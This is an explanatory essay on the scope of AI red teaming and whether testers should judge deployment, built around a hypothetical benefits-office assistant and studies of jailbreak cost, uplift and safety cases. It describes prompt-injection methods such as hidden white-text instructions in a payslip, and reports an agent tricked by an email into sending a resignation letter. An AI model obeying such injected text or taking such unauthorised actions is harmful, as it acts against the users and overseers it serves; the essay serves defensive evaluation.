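# Should security testers of AI systems also judge whether the systems should be deployed?

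## What do AI security tests cover, and what would a wider scope add?

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) often hire people to attack their systems and find flaws before a real attacker does. In ordinary computer security, this work usually takes the form of a penetration test, an authorised attack within agreed limits. People in AI more often speak of red teaming. A red team is a group assigned to act as an adversary or critic, and in AI it usually tries to make a model or product misbehave. Some testers work for the developer, while others are external evaluators, who do not work for the organisation that builds or deploys the system.

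Every test has a scope, which sets what the testers may examine, which methods they may use, and which questions their report must answer. Testers of AI security are normally asked to find flaws. They could also be asked to judge a system's guardrails, the measures meant to prevent its misuse, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Or they could be asked to judge the deployment itself. Deployment means putting a system into use for a given purpose, with given users, data and permissions, as when a company releases a new model to the public or a town hall buys a chatbot. Practitioners disagree about how far a tester's job extends, and a good reason for having testers judge guardrails may not be a reason for having them judge deployment.

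A hypothetical city benefits office illustrates the difference. It pays 40,000 claimants and wants an AI assistant that can read the documents they email, such as payslips, tenancy agreements and medical certificates, and suspend or release payments based on them. The head of the office is the deployment owner, the person or body that decides whether a system goes into use and is responsible for the result. She has hired a security firm to test the assistant before deployment.

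### Why one name covers two kinds of test

AI red teaming can mean testing whether a system can be attacked or testing whether it produces harmful content. *AI security testing*, a guide from the OWASP AI Exchange, covers only attacks on the system, such as corrupting the training data, copying the model, or inserting instructions into the text it reads. The Exchange is a project of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation for software security. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, describes testers entering prompts to see whether a model generates harmful content. In Ofcom's example, a social media platform plans a chatbot that children are likely to use, and its red team finds that misspelt prompts get pornography past the filters.

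*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) traces how "red teaming" came to mean both security testing and testing for harmful output. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018 and widened its remit from security holes to failures such as offensive or false output. In 2022, OpenAI had experts test its image generator DALL·E 2 for bias, harassment and disinformation, and Anthropic had crowdworkers provoke a language model into harmful replies and let them decide what counted as harmful. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, included security vulnerabilities, discriminatory output and the risk of misuse in its definition of red teaming.

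Part of the reason is technical. A security practitioner told Singh and colleagues that a language model takes in instructions and data as text through the same channel. A sentence in a user's message or an attached file can therefore pass for a command. Attackers exploit this with prompt injection, which disguises malicious input as a legitimate prompt. A jailbreak, an attack that gets round a model's guardrails, requires only a keyboard. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get bomb-making instructions is a customer who has defeated a security measure, so attacking the system and misusing it are hard to separate in such cases. The same testers can look for both with the same techniques.

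Some tests of misuse involve no intrusion. In 2023 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, had people role-play planning a biological attack and compared the plans they made with a language model to those they made without one. The comparison was meant to measure marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what people could already do without it. A model can also do harm when nobody attacks or misuses it, if a person asks an ordinary question and acts on a false answer. Thinking like an attacker is less useful for finding these harms. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

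OWASP's general guidance now covers both jobs. A guide that OWASP (2025) announced that January dealt with vulnerabilities in the model itself, prompt injection, and the pitfalls of connecting a model to other systems. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October 2026, covers the security, safety and robustness of models, applications and agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as produce text. The benefits assistant is an agent in this sense.

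### The steps of an ordinary engagement

The OWASP manual divides an engagement into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, described each phase when the draft went out for public comment in July. The final text may differ in detail from the vendor's account, but the sequence is familiar in security work.

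A test starts with planning, when the client and testers define the objectives, bring together the right skills and set the rules of engagement. At the benefits office, those rules might forbid the testers to touch real claimants' files and give them a number to call if a payment actually goes through. Under the guide from Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, planners study the target system and how people use it before they decide the type and scope of the red teaming.

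The planners also need a threat model, a statement of who might attack or misuse a system, with what resources and to what end. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, treats it as the design choice on which all the others depend, because it determines which kinds of attack are in scope and which results count as harmful. CSET gives the example of a bank that hires a team to break into its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears someone who could persuade a clerk to open the door, it gives the team personnel files. A team with lockpicks will learn little about whether the clerk can be persuaded. Neither team will report on whether the branch should hold so much cash, because that was not part of the assignment.

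One of CSET's two worked examples resembles the benefits office case. A company's assistant can read, write and send emails and has access to private data. Attackers with some knowledge of the system could hide instructions in a message, and the assistant may follow them and send company data to outsiders. One possible defence is for the assistant to ignore such messages and alert a human. The other example is a general chatbot that gives false legal advice. Its threat model includes no attacker, only ordinary users without legal training, who may be fined for using false information in court. A threat model can therefore cover much more than attacks, if its writer chooses.

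The choice of testing software also narrows the scope. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly against a model, and found that each tool has a threat model built in. A tool that tries to trick an email assistant into leaking data doesn't reliably measure how likely the same assistant is to wreck digital infrastructure by itself, with no attacker present. If the security firm at the benefits office uses a standard injection tool, it will have limited the scope of its test without discussing that decision with anyone.

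Testing begins with reconnaissance, in which the testers gather what they can about the target. NeuralTrust gives the example of inferring the underlying model family from how the system refuses unsafe requests. The testers also map every point where an outsider can reach or influence the system, and then they attack. At the benefits office, a tester might email a payslip with a line of white text on a white background that tells the assistant to release the sender's suspended payment. The OWASP AI Exchange guide advises sending such a document by the real intake route, with the filters, permissions and model version that the live system will have, and repeating the attempt, because the same input can produce different results. The guide also recommends bypassing the model and sending forged commands straight to the access controls, because a rule that exists only in the model's written instructions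 is no barrier to an injection.

Testers next examine how far the effects of a successful attack extend. An attacker may be able to corrupt an agent's memory so that the compromise outlasts the session, or push the agent into actions it should not be able to take. If a caseworker has to approve each suspension, the caseworker is also a target. The OWASP AI Exchange guide includes tests of whether false urgency or a large number of approval requests can lead a person to approve one that should be refused.

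Testers then rate the severity of their findings. For agents, OWASP AI Exchange has testers rank findings by how much the system can do unsupervised, whether the effect persists across sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it. A system fails a prompt injection test if the harm is too severe given how likely the attack is, and testers should assume that attackers know the published attacks. If the attack succeeds but sets off an alarm, and staff can respond in time, the system may still pass. Where the harm is dangerous content, testers ask how hard it would be to find the same content elsewhere, which is the question of marginal risk again. So a pass or fail in an ordinary security test already includes some judgement about guardrails, but that judgement covers one attack at a time and requires testers to have a standard for what is acceptable.

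The report gives the evidence and, increasingly, numbers. NeuralTrust lists the attack success rate, the false-positive rate and pass@k, which here means the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently works with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Even an attack that works only 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once if the attacker sends a hundred emails. The report should also list what the testers left out, because OWASP AI Exchange counts gaps in coverage as findings.

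The last stage is repair and retest. Engineers fix what they can, add the successful attacks to the routine checks that run whenever the software changes, and write rules so that monitoring staff will notice similar attempts. The testers then try again. The risk that remains after all planned repairs and guardrails are in place is called the residual risk.

### Where the deployment question drops out

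No one asks during these steps whether the benefits office should be doing this. The client and testers leave out the deployment question, whether a particular deployment should go ahead even if every known flaw were repaired, when they agree the scope in the first step. They discuss the deployment in detail then, but only to describe the target, because testers need to know its purpose, users and permissions to design realistic attacks. The planning document therefore lists the power to suspend a family's income as something an attacker might abuse.

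The later parts of the test have the same omission. The threat model lists people who might attack or misuse the assistant, the severity ratings rank what those people could achieve, and the retest checks the repairs. The report has no section where a tester could conclude that no software should hold this power. The severity ratings come closest, because irreversible effects and unsupervised action make a finding more serious. But they only raise the score of an attack, and the natural response to a high score is to block the attack and leave the assistant's power unchanged.

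No phase of the OWASP manual is a decision on release, although a client could ask for a view on release during planning. Ofcom goes further, and includes among its ten good practices that firms should keep open the option of ending a model's roll-out if the vulnerabilities prove excessive. This ties the test to a release decision, which many engagements don't do. But the advice is for the firm rather than the testers, and the decision still depends on the number of vulnerabilities, so a chatbot or benefits assistant with none would go ahead.

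### What practitioners dispute

Singh and colleagues give the fullest account of how testers see the boundaries of their job. Their study was a joint project of the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit organisation. They interviewed 26 practitioners and participants, surveyed the literature and took part as observers in three public events. One was a contest at the DEF CON security conference in August 2023, where visitors hunted for 21 kinds of failure in models from eight developers. At another, election officials and other experts rated five models' answers to questions about voting. The third, in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, combined red teaming with a look at how AI might serve Black residents in everyday life. The interviews date largely from 2023, and 26 interviews can show the range of opinion but not how common each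 opinion is. The Alliance had also helped host the DEF CON contest, so the study had a connection to one of the events it observed.

Most of the practitioners thought red teaming works best just before deployment, after all other assessments. One said this was because the use case and context are known by then. Another said her team red-teams only major releases because doing it for every small change would cost too much and slow experiments down. A third pointed to models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are released publicly, because the developer cannot take back a dangerous capability once others have copies. An auditor of algorithms disagreed. He argued that someone trying to break a product isn't using it as people do in daily life, so the test reveals little about how the product affects people. He wanted an exercise beforehand to imagine how a system will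 interact with society, followed by an empirical study once people are using it.

The interviewees said little about how late testing affects the case for a wider scope. Testers who arrive last know the most about the deployment, so they can comment on it better than anyone who saw only a plan. But by then the office has probably signed the contract and told its staff the starting date, so a judgement on whether to deploy comes when it is hardest to act on. Singh and colleagues make a related complaint about public events, which let people evaluate systems that companies have already built but give them no say over systems still in development.

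The interviewees also disagreed about what belongs to the job. One security specialist said that colleagues deny that work on fairness, transparency and ethics is red teaming. Another, whom the study calls Will, thought that much of what AI companies call red teaming is routine checking they should have done earlier, whereas a real red team looks for what nobody has considered. His view would widen the job. He said his task was "to tell you that you needed to have a risk assessment," rather than to attack models. Other practitioners prefer to leave the definition open while they experiment.

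Part of this disagreement is about what "red teaming" means. Singh and colleagues describe three families of methods in established red teaming. Vulnerability probes, which include penetration tests, use attacks to look for weaknesses. In simulations, participants act out an attack or a failure. In a pre-mortem, for example, they assume that a plan has already failed and work out why. Alternative analysis assigns someone to make the best possible case against the prevailing view. At the benefits office, a red team using alternative analysis would argue against buying the assistant, while a security firm hired for a penetration test would not. A client who asks for "red teaming" could reasonably expect either.

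It is fairly easy to agree that a model has leaked private information and much harder to agree that it has treated people fairly. The study takes this contrast from a survey by Feffer and colleagues. The further a test moves from leaks towards fairness, the more its result depends on whose standards the testers apply.

### Three questions about one system

Much of the disagreement is easier to follow if we separate three questions: whether someone can break the system, whether its guardrails are adequate, and whether this deployment should go ahead.

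At the benefits office, breaking the system would mean getting it to do something its designers meant to prevent. A tester might use the payslip with white text, try to get the assistant to read out another claimant's medical certificate, or try to stop a tenant's payment by impersonating the landlord. One success shows that the attack is possible, and the firm can hand over the email that worked.

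Guardrails are adequate if they keep the risk of misuse below a level that someone has set as acceptable. Some misuse exploits no flaw in the software. If a fraudster sends a well-forged payslip, for example, the assistant reads the figures correctly and releases the money. Suppose, for illustration, that 40,000 claimants each send one document a month, one document in a thousand is such a forgery, and the office's checks catch 95% of them. Then 40 forgeries arrive each month and two succeed. The head of the office or the city council has to decide whether two is too many, because the test can't settle that. Without a set limit, the testers can supply an estimate but have nothing to compare it with.

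Even if there were no forgers and every known flaw were fixed, the office would still have to decide whether to deploy the assistant, because it will misread some honest documents. If it wrongly suspends one payment in 200, then 200 of the 40,000 claimants go without money the city owes them. How bad that is depends on how quickly the office can restore a payment, how many mistakes caseworkers make now, what the law allows a machine to decide, and what the office gains by the change. It also depends on the alternatives. The same model could read the documents and flag doubtful ones, but leave every suspension to a caseworker. That would be a different deployment because the assistant's permissions differ, and someone who rejects the first could well accept the second.

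The answer to one of these three questions doesn't determine the answers to the others. Testers may break the assistant and still find its guardrails adequate, if a low cap on each payment keeps the losses small. Even if they fail to break it in a month of trying, the office may have no good reason to let software cut off people's rent money. A deployment that everyone agrees is worthwhile may have to wait for a repair.

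The two possible extensions of the security firm's scope therefore require different work. To judge the guardrails, the firm would have to look at fraud that exploits no flaw, estimate how much misuse gets past all the defences together, and compare that estimate with the office's limit. This would still be a test of the assistant. To judge the deployment, the firm would need the caseworkers' error rate, the time an appeal takes and an interpretation of benefits law, none of which it can learn by attacking the software. Neither extension would give the firm the authority to refuse the release. Unless someone gave it that power separately, its opinion would go to the head of the office along with the list of flaws.

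## Can a test show that guardrails are adequate to prevent misuse?

By December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets past a system's guardrails across a range of harmful requests. If a successful bypass were enough to make guardrails inadequate, all of these systems would have failed, and the tests would not help a buyer choose between them.

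However, AISI's experts needed about 40 times as much effort to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. Several hours might put off someone acting on a whim but would hardly delay someone who has been planning an attack for a year. AISI also warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answer could be wrong or a novice might be unable to use it.

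Getting past the guardrails therefore does not by itself show that they are inadequate. Testers can prove a bypass by demonstrating it, but to call the guardrails inadequate they also need a threat model, an estimate of the effort an attacker would need, an estimate of the harm a bypass makes possible, and a threshold that someone has set. If the security firm at the benefits office needs three weeks to get one forged payslip past the assistant, and the office caps each payment at £200, the fraud would bring in too little to justify the effort, unless the same trick works for every payslip after that.

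### How much a clean test proves

Now suppose the firm makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. A system with *p* = 1% would therefore pass such a test about 5% of the time, and a system with a larger *p* would pass even less often. This makes the 95% upper bound on *p* about 1%. When no attempt succeeds, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so the firm would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to bring it down to 0.1%.

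The firm can't conclude from this that nobody will get through. If the true chance is 0.1% per attempt, 300 attempts will all fail 74% of the time. Attackers who make 1,000 attempts between them would still have about a 63% chance of at least one success. CSET likewise said after a workshop on AI testing that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does.

A test that finds no failures is more useful when misuse consists of many small, separate acts. The benefits office expects about 40 forged documents a month. If the firm submits 300 forgeries and the checks catch them all, it can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% get through, or 0.4 a month on average. If the city council's limit is two a month, the checks are well within it.

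But this holds only if the firm's attempts are independent and resemble what real fraudsters do. Three hundred variations on one idea are closer to a single attempt than to 300. Attackers can also adjust each request after seeing which ones the model refuses, so their chance of success may rise as they go. And once someone posts a universal jailbreak, the next person's chance is close to 100% until the developer blocks it, however low it was before. The useful measures are then how long it takes someone to find a method and how long the developer takes to respond. Automation shortens the search. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

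The lack of independence can also favour the defender. If a developer bans an account after a few suspicious requests, an attacker can't make 1,000 attempts from it, so the 63% figure overstates the danger.

### Measuring the effort of a bypass

The rate of successful bypasses per attempt is hard to interpret when attackers learn and share methods, so many evaluators measure how much work a bypass takes. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, introduced a test that gives a model the same harmful requests first in plain form and then in disguise. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats the two results as measures of separate properties, because systems with similar scores on the plain requests can differ substantially in how easily someone can bypass their guardrails.

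Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a bypass. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's filters for its models, red-teamers receive a set of harmful questions and look for one strategy that gets detailed answers to all of them. The researchers also ask a model without guardrails the same questions, and count a red-teamer's answer as a success if it scores at least half as high as the unguarded model's. They classify an attack that succeeds on more than five of eight questions as a high-risk vulnerability. CSET also recommends a comparison with an unguarded version. Without that comparison, testers can't tell whether a poor answer is due to the guardrails or to the model's lack of knowledge.

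Even the number of attempts is open to interpretation. The Anthropic researchers leave out the queries of anyone who had 5% or fewer of their queries refused, because such people may be using their access for something other than red-teaming. Counting those queries as failed attacks would have made the guardrails look stronger than they were.

*Red-teaming*, a short essay by a practitioner, describes how limited time forces testers to choose between studying one kind of attack in depth and studying many superficially. Because there are no common standards, two teams may test the same model with different scope, access and timelines, and their results will be hard to compare.

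Guardrails can be strong in one area and weak in another. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow category of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. A tester who gave a single verdict on this model's guardrails would mislead readers about at least one of these categories.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, estimates in dollars the effort needed to break a model's guardrails. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers automatically generated a large range of attacks and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated what an attacker with their toolkit would spend to find one. They estimated that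 an attacker could cover every domain for Grok 4.5 with $58 and break Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000. All these figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert's skill increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

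Scale AI, a company that red-teams models for AI developers, businesses and public bodies, counts harmful answers instead. In September 2026 it ran 1,849 human-written prompts about cyber misuse against six models. A language model marked an answer as a violation if the answer was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

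These rates show how the models compare on one set of prompts, but they don't measure an attacker's chance of success. Each prompt was a single message, but a real attacker can send more. A rate just under 1% would still mean up to 18 harmful answers, and an attacker may need only one. Oathout and colleagues advise developers to test a model as attackers use it, as a coding agent that writes and runs code, and to have cyber experts judge what it builds.

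Scale also treats a wrongful refusal as a failure. Most people who ask a model about cybersecurity are developers, students and defenders, and they need much the same knowledge and tools as attackers. Scale's graders therefore score what the user asked for separately from how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. If a model provides a working scanner, which looks for weak points in software, they rate the finding medium when the user wanted to check their own code and critical when the user named a target. The testers also write four versions of each topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. A model that refused everything would have a violation rate of zero but would fail this check.

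Scale sells such tests, so it benefits if clients believe that models differ widely and that judging them takes expertise. The gap between 44% and under 1% is too large to dismiss because of that interest, but an independent evaluator should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the exact percentages.

### What a bypass gives the attacker

Someone who gets a forbidden answer from a model still has to use it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main ways to assess misuse: automated tests, red-teaming by experts, and human uplift trials. Automated tests are easy to repeat but poorly model the back-and-forth of a real project. An uplift trial compares people who have a model with people who don't, as RAND did with its role-played attack plans.

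*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together simulate how someone might produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous exchanges, so the trial gives some idea of what an attacker would gain by getting past them.

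Access to the models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people who had language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 who didn't (6.6%). The models seem to have helped with some parts of the work. Of the people who had them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and at 21 of 22 stages a larger share of them got through. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that access multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models reduced success, to 2.62.

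The effect was small partly because participants struggled to get accurate answers. In the DNA assembly task, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

A tester who gets a model of that generation to answer forbidden questions has therefore not shown that a novice could carry out the plan. But the trial also did not show that guardrails were unnecessary. So few people in either group finished that the researchers had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had also simplified the tasks and provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They studied novices, but someone with training might get more out of the same answers. The researchers caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate, and the models they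 tested are now more than a year old.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives more reason for concern. It says models are up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and that protocols they wrote have proved feasible in a real laboratory. AISI tested the quality of the advice, while the trial measured what beginners managed to do with it, so both results can be right. To judge guardrails, a tester needs to know which kind of person the threat model covers.

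### From a test result to a risk estimate

A developer needs some way to combine these measurements. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out a five-step process. Its "safeguards" are what the other sources here call guardrails. The developer begins by stating what the guardrails must achieve. For example, a policy that forbids users to carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the guardrails prevent them from doing so. The developer should also name the attackers in question and any assumptions.

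The developer then lists the guardrails it plans to use. Some stop a user from getting harmful output, some keep attackers from using the system at all, and some keep the other guardrails working. Next the developer gathers evidence from red-teaming, fixed sets of prompts and automated attacks, and has third parties either collect some of it or check it. Since people will find new jailbreaks, the developer also plans regular reassessments. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and writes a justification that outsiders can criticise.

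This final decision is the adequacy judgement, and the five steps don't include a number to base it on. AISI returned to the problem that May in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which is about which measurements to use and what thresholds to set for a given level of risk. It presents a safety case by researchers from AISI, Redwood Research and other organisations as a worked example. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes its definition of a safety case from a UK defence standard: an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A developer can base its case on the model being incapable of helping with the harm, but if the model is capable, the case has to depend on measures such as guardrails.

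*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant would, without guardrails, help novices cause large-scale harm. The paper defines novices as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer wants to show that the expected harm stays below a threshold.

Experts on the threat first write a representative set of harmful requests. Members of a red team then try to get the AI system to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each member has got answered after a given amount of time. The developer doesn't ban anyone during this main test, because bans would interrupt the work. Instead, it tells the testers when they would have lost an account, and adds the time that a separate team needed to get round the identity checks. The result is *E*(*r*),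 the time needed to evade the guardrails for *r* requests.

The developer next asks whether this delay would make a difference to real attackers. If a novice with an unguarded assistant makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. With guardrails, the same progress takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days. The yearly risk is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful attempt, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral is simply the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer calculates *R* for the guarded assistant and for a world without the assistant. The difference between them is the marginal risk, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift.

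Suppose, for example, that ten people a year attempt a crime that would do £10 million of damage, and that each gives up after 100 days. The red team finds that getting round the guardrails would take 50 of those days. The attackers then make as much progress as they would in 50 days with an unguarded assistant, which we can suppose gives them a 3% chance of success.

| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Expected damage per year | Amount the assistant adds |
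|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | £1 million | none |
| Assistant without guardrails | 10% | £10 million | £9 million |
| Assistant with guardrails | 3% | £3 million | £2 million |

The guardrails are adequate if the threshold is £3 million of added damage a year, but not if it is £1 million. If 100 people a year make the attempt instead of ten, the assistant adds £20 million of damage, which exceeds both thresholds. The red team's result is 50 days in every case. The other numbers come from threat experts and from tests of what the model can do, and trials like the one by Hong and colleagues provide evidence about the gap between the first two rows.

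The estimate also changes after release. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the 50 days shrink to almost nothing and the added damage rises towards £9 million a year. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working while the assistant is in use, and look for jailbreaks wherever attackers would. If the estimate is on course to cross the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the guardrails or restrict access. In a simulation with example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because novices need a long time to complete such a project. One month would be quick enough in that case, but much too slow if an attacker could do the damage in a few days.

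Clymer and colleagues describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. It assumes, for example, that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without guardrails. The wider case also requires the red team to be more competent than the average novice, and the model to behave in tests as it does in use. The researchers respond that a developer can choose pessimistic values, but concede that too much pessimism produces false alarms and burdens companies unnecessarily.

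They believe that an uncertain model is generally better than none. A sceptic could reply that the calculation turns a series of guesses into a figure that looks like a measurement. Writing the guesses down is still useful, since anyone who doubts that only ten people a year would try can change that number and see how the result changes. But the final figure also depends on inputs from people other than the testers, so it would be misleading for a developer to present it as something the testers found.

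The method is also hard to apply when a few requests can do significant harm. At the benefits office, an attacker needs only one successful document to release a payment, so measuring how long attackers take to collect a series of answers is of little use. The office would learn more from how many false payments get through and how much money it can recover. The safety case also covers only novices. For well-funded groups, the developer needs a separate argument that the assistant doesn't add much to what they can already do.

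### Where the threshold comes from

If nobody has set a threshold for a system, testers have no generally accepted one to use instead. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, compared AI companies' safety policies and observed that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. AISI listed no revised edition of its principles among its posts up to late October 2026, although that month it published its views on technical best practice for frontier developers.

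Alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a partial substitute, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that a frontier model should be able to withstand. FAR.AI built the standard entirely from defences that other developers already use in their products, so a developer whose model falls short can't easily claim that better protection is impossible. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states, however, that meeting the standard doesn't certify a model as secure.

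The standard compares guardrails with those in the rest of the industry, and even the industry's best may not be good enough. FAR.AI estimates that getting past the guardrails costs more than $14,000 for the strongest models, over a hundred times the price for the weakest. But the novices in an example by Clymer and colleagues have up to $30,000, so some of them might be able to afford it. Whether that matters depends on what they could do with the answers, which the price doesn't measure.

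### Which opinions a tester can support

The conclusion a tester can best support is that guardrails fail a stated requirement. Suppose a developer requires that a novice should need at least a week to get usable instructions for an attack. If a tester with no more skill or money than that novice gets usable instructions in an afternoon, and they are as good as an unguarded model's, the guardrails are inadequate for this purpose. One such success is enough, provided the tester can repeat it and had no help that a novice would lack. If the requirement is a maximum rate, such as two fraudulent payments a month, the tester also has to estimate how often the method would work and how many people would use it.

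Testers can also compare guardrails without any threshold. They can say that a new version takes 40 times as long to jailbreak as the old one, or that its guardrails are much weaker for cyberattacks than for biology. These comparisons help a developer decide where to focus its effort and a buyer choose between two products, but they don't show that the stronger guardrails are adequate.

A favourable opinion must state the conditions it depends on. At the benefits office, the security firm could write that it submitted 300 forged documents of the kinds the office has seen before, and that none got through. It could add that fewer than one forgery a month should succeed, against the council's limit of two, if forgeries continue to arrive at about 40 a month and fraudsters don't find a better method. The firm should also say who supplied the figure of 40, and advise the office to repeat the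 test whenever the model, the checks or the forgeries change. The head of the office can rely on such an opinion because she can see what would make it wrong.

The firm could not honestly write that the guardrails will prevent misuse, however many test attempts it made. Unless the council sets a limit, the firm should also leave out the word "adequate".

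## What should testers conclude when a flaw cannot be repaired?

Security testers normally recommend a repair for each flaw they report. If the firm at the benefits office finds that claimants can get the assistant to open each other's files, it tells the office to tighten the access controls and then checks that the change works. The head of the office doesn't have to reconsider the assistant, because she can expect the engineers to fix the flaw before launch. But if nobody knows how to repair a flaw, the firm can only advise her to accept it, limit the damage, or leave all or part of the assistant switched off. The firm's ordinary security work has then led it to advise on whether to deploy the assistant and with which permissions, even if nobody has widened the scope of that work.

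### Why prompt injection has no complete repair

Prompt injection is the clearest example. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares it with SQL injection, an older attack on websites that use SQL, a language for querying databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor can add commands and may be able to read or change the whole database. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

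This remedy doesn't work for a language model, which has no separate channel for data. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document together. Developers can mark which part is the document and train the model to prioritize their own instructions. Both measures make an attack less likely to work, but neither guarantees that the model will ignore instructions in the document. David C thinks it very possible that developers will never fully prevent prompt injection.

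David C compares a large language model (LLM) to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Engineers can fix this flaw in conventional software, but he considers LLMs "inherently confusable", so developers can only make attacks rarer and less harmful. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". His technical post for security professionals thus includes advice about deployment.

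Two weeks later, OpenAI made a similar admission about ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to find injections that work on this agent. The attacking model proposes an injection, receives a simulation of how the agent would reason and act, and revises the injection. In one demonstration, it put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI retrained the agent on the discovered attacks and gave the new version to all Atlas users.

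OpenAI still considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compares it to online scams. It kept Atlas on the market and advised users to limit the agent's access to accounts they are logged in to, review its confirmation requests, and give it narrow tasks. OpenAI benefits if people trust Atlas, which is a reason for caution about its forecast that the risk will fall substantially. Its admission that the problem will probably last is more credible, because OpenAI gains nothing by exaggerating the problem. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, wrote that the admission raised questions about whether agents can ever operate safely across the open web.

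### Defences in late 2026

In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Research that November made progress but also showed how easily developers can overestimate a defence. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes experiments by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They used two automated tools to attack a small model, then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks. One tool had found 7,132 attacks and the other 4,282, but the copy trained on the larger collection did worse against new attacks on 40 difficult tasks. The most effective attack hijacked it on 19 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy.

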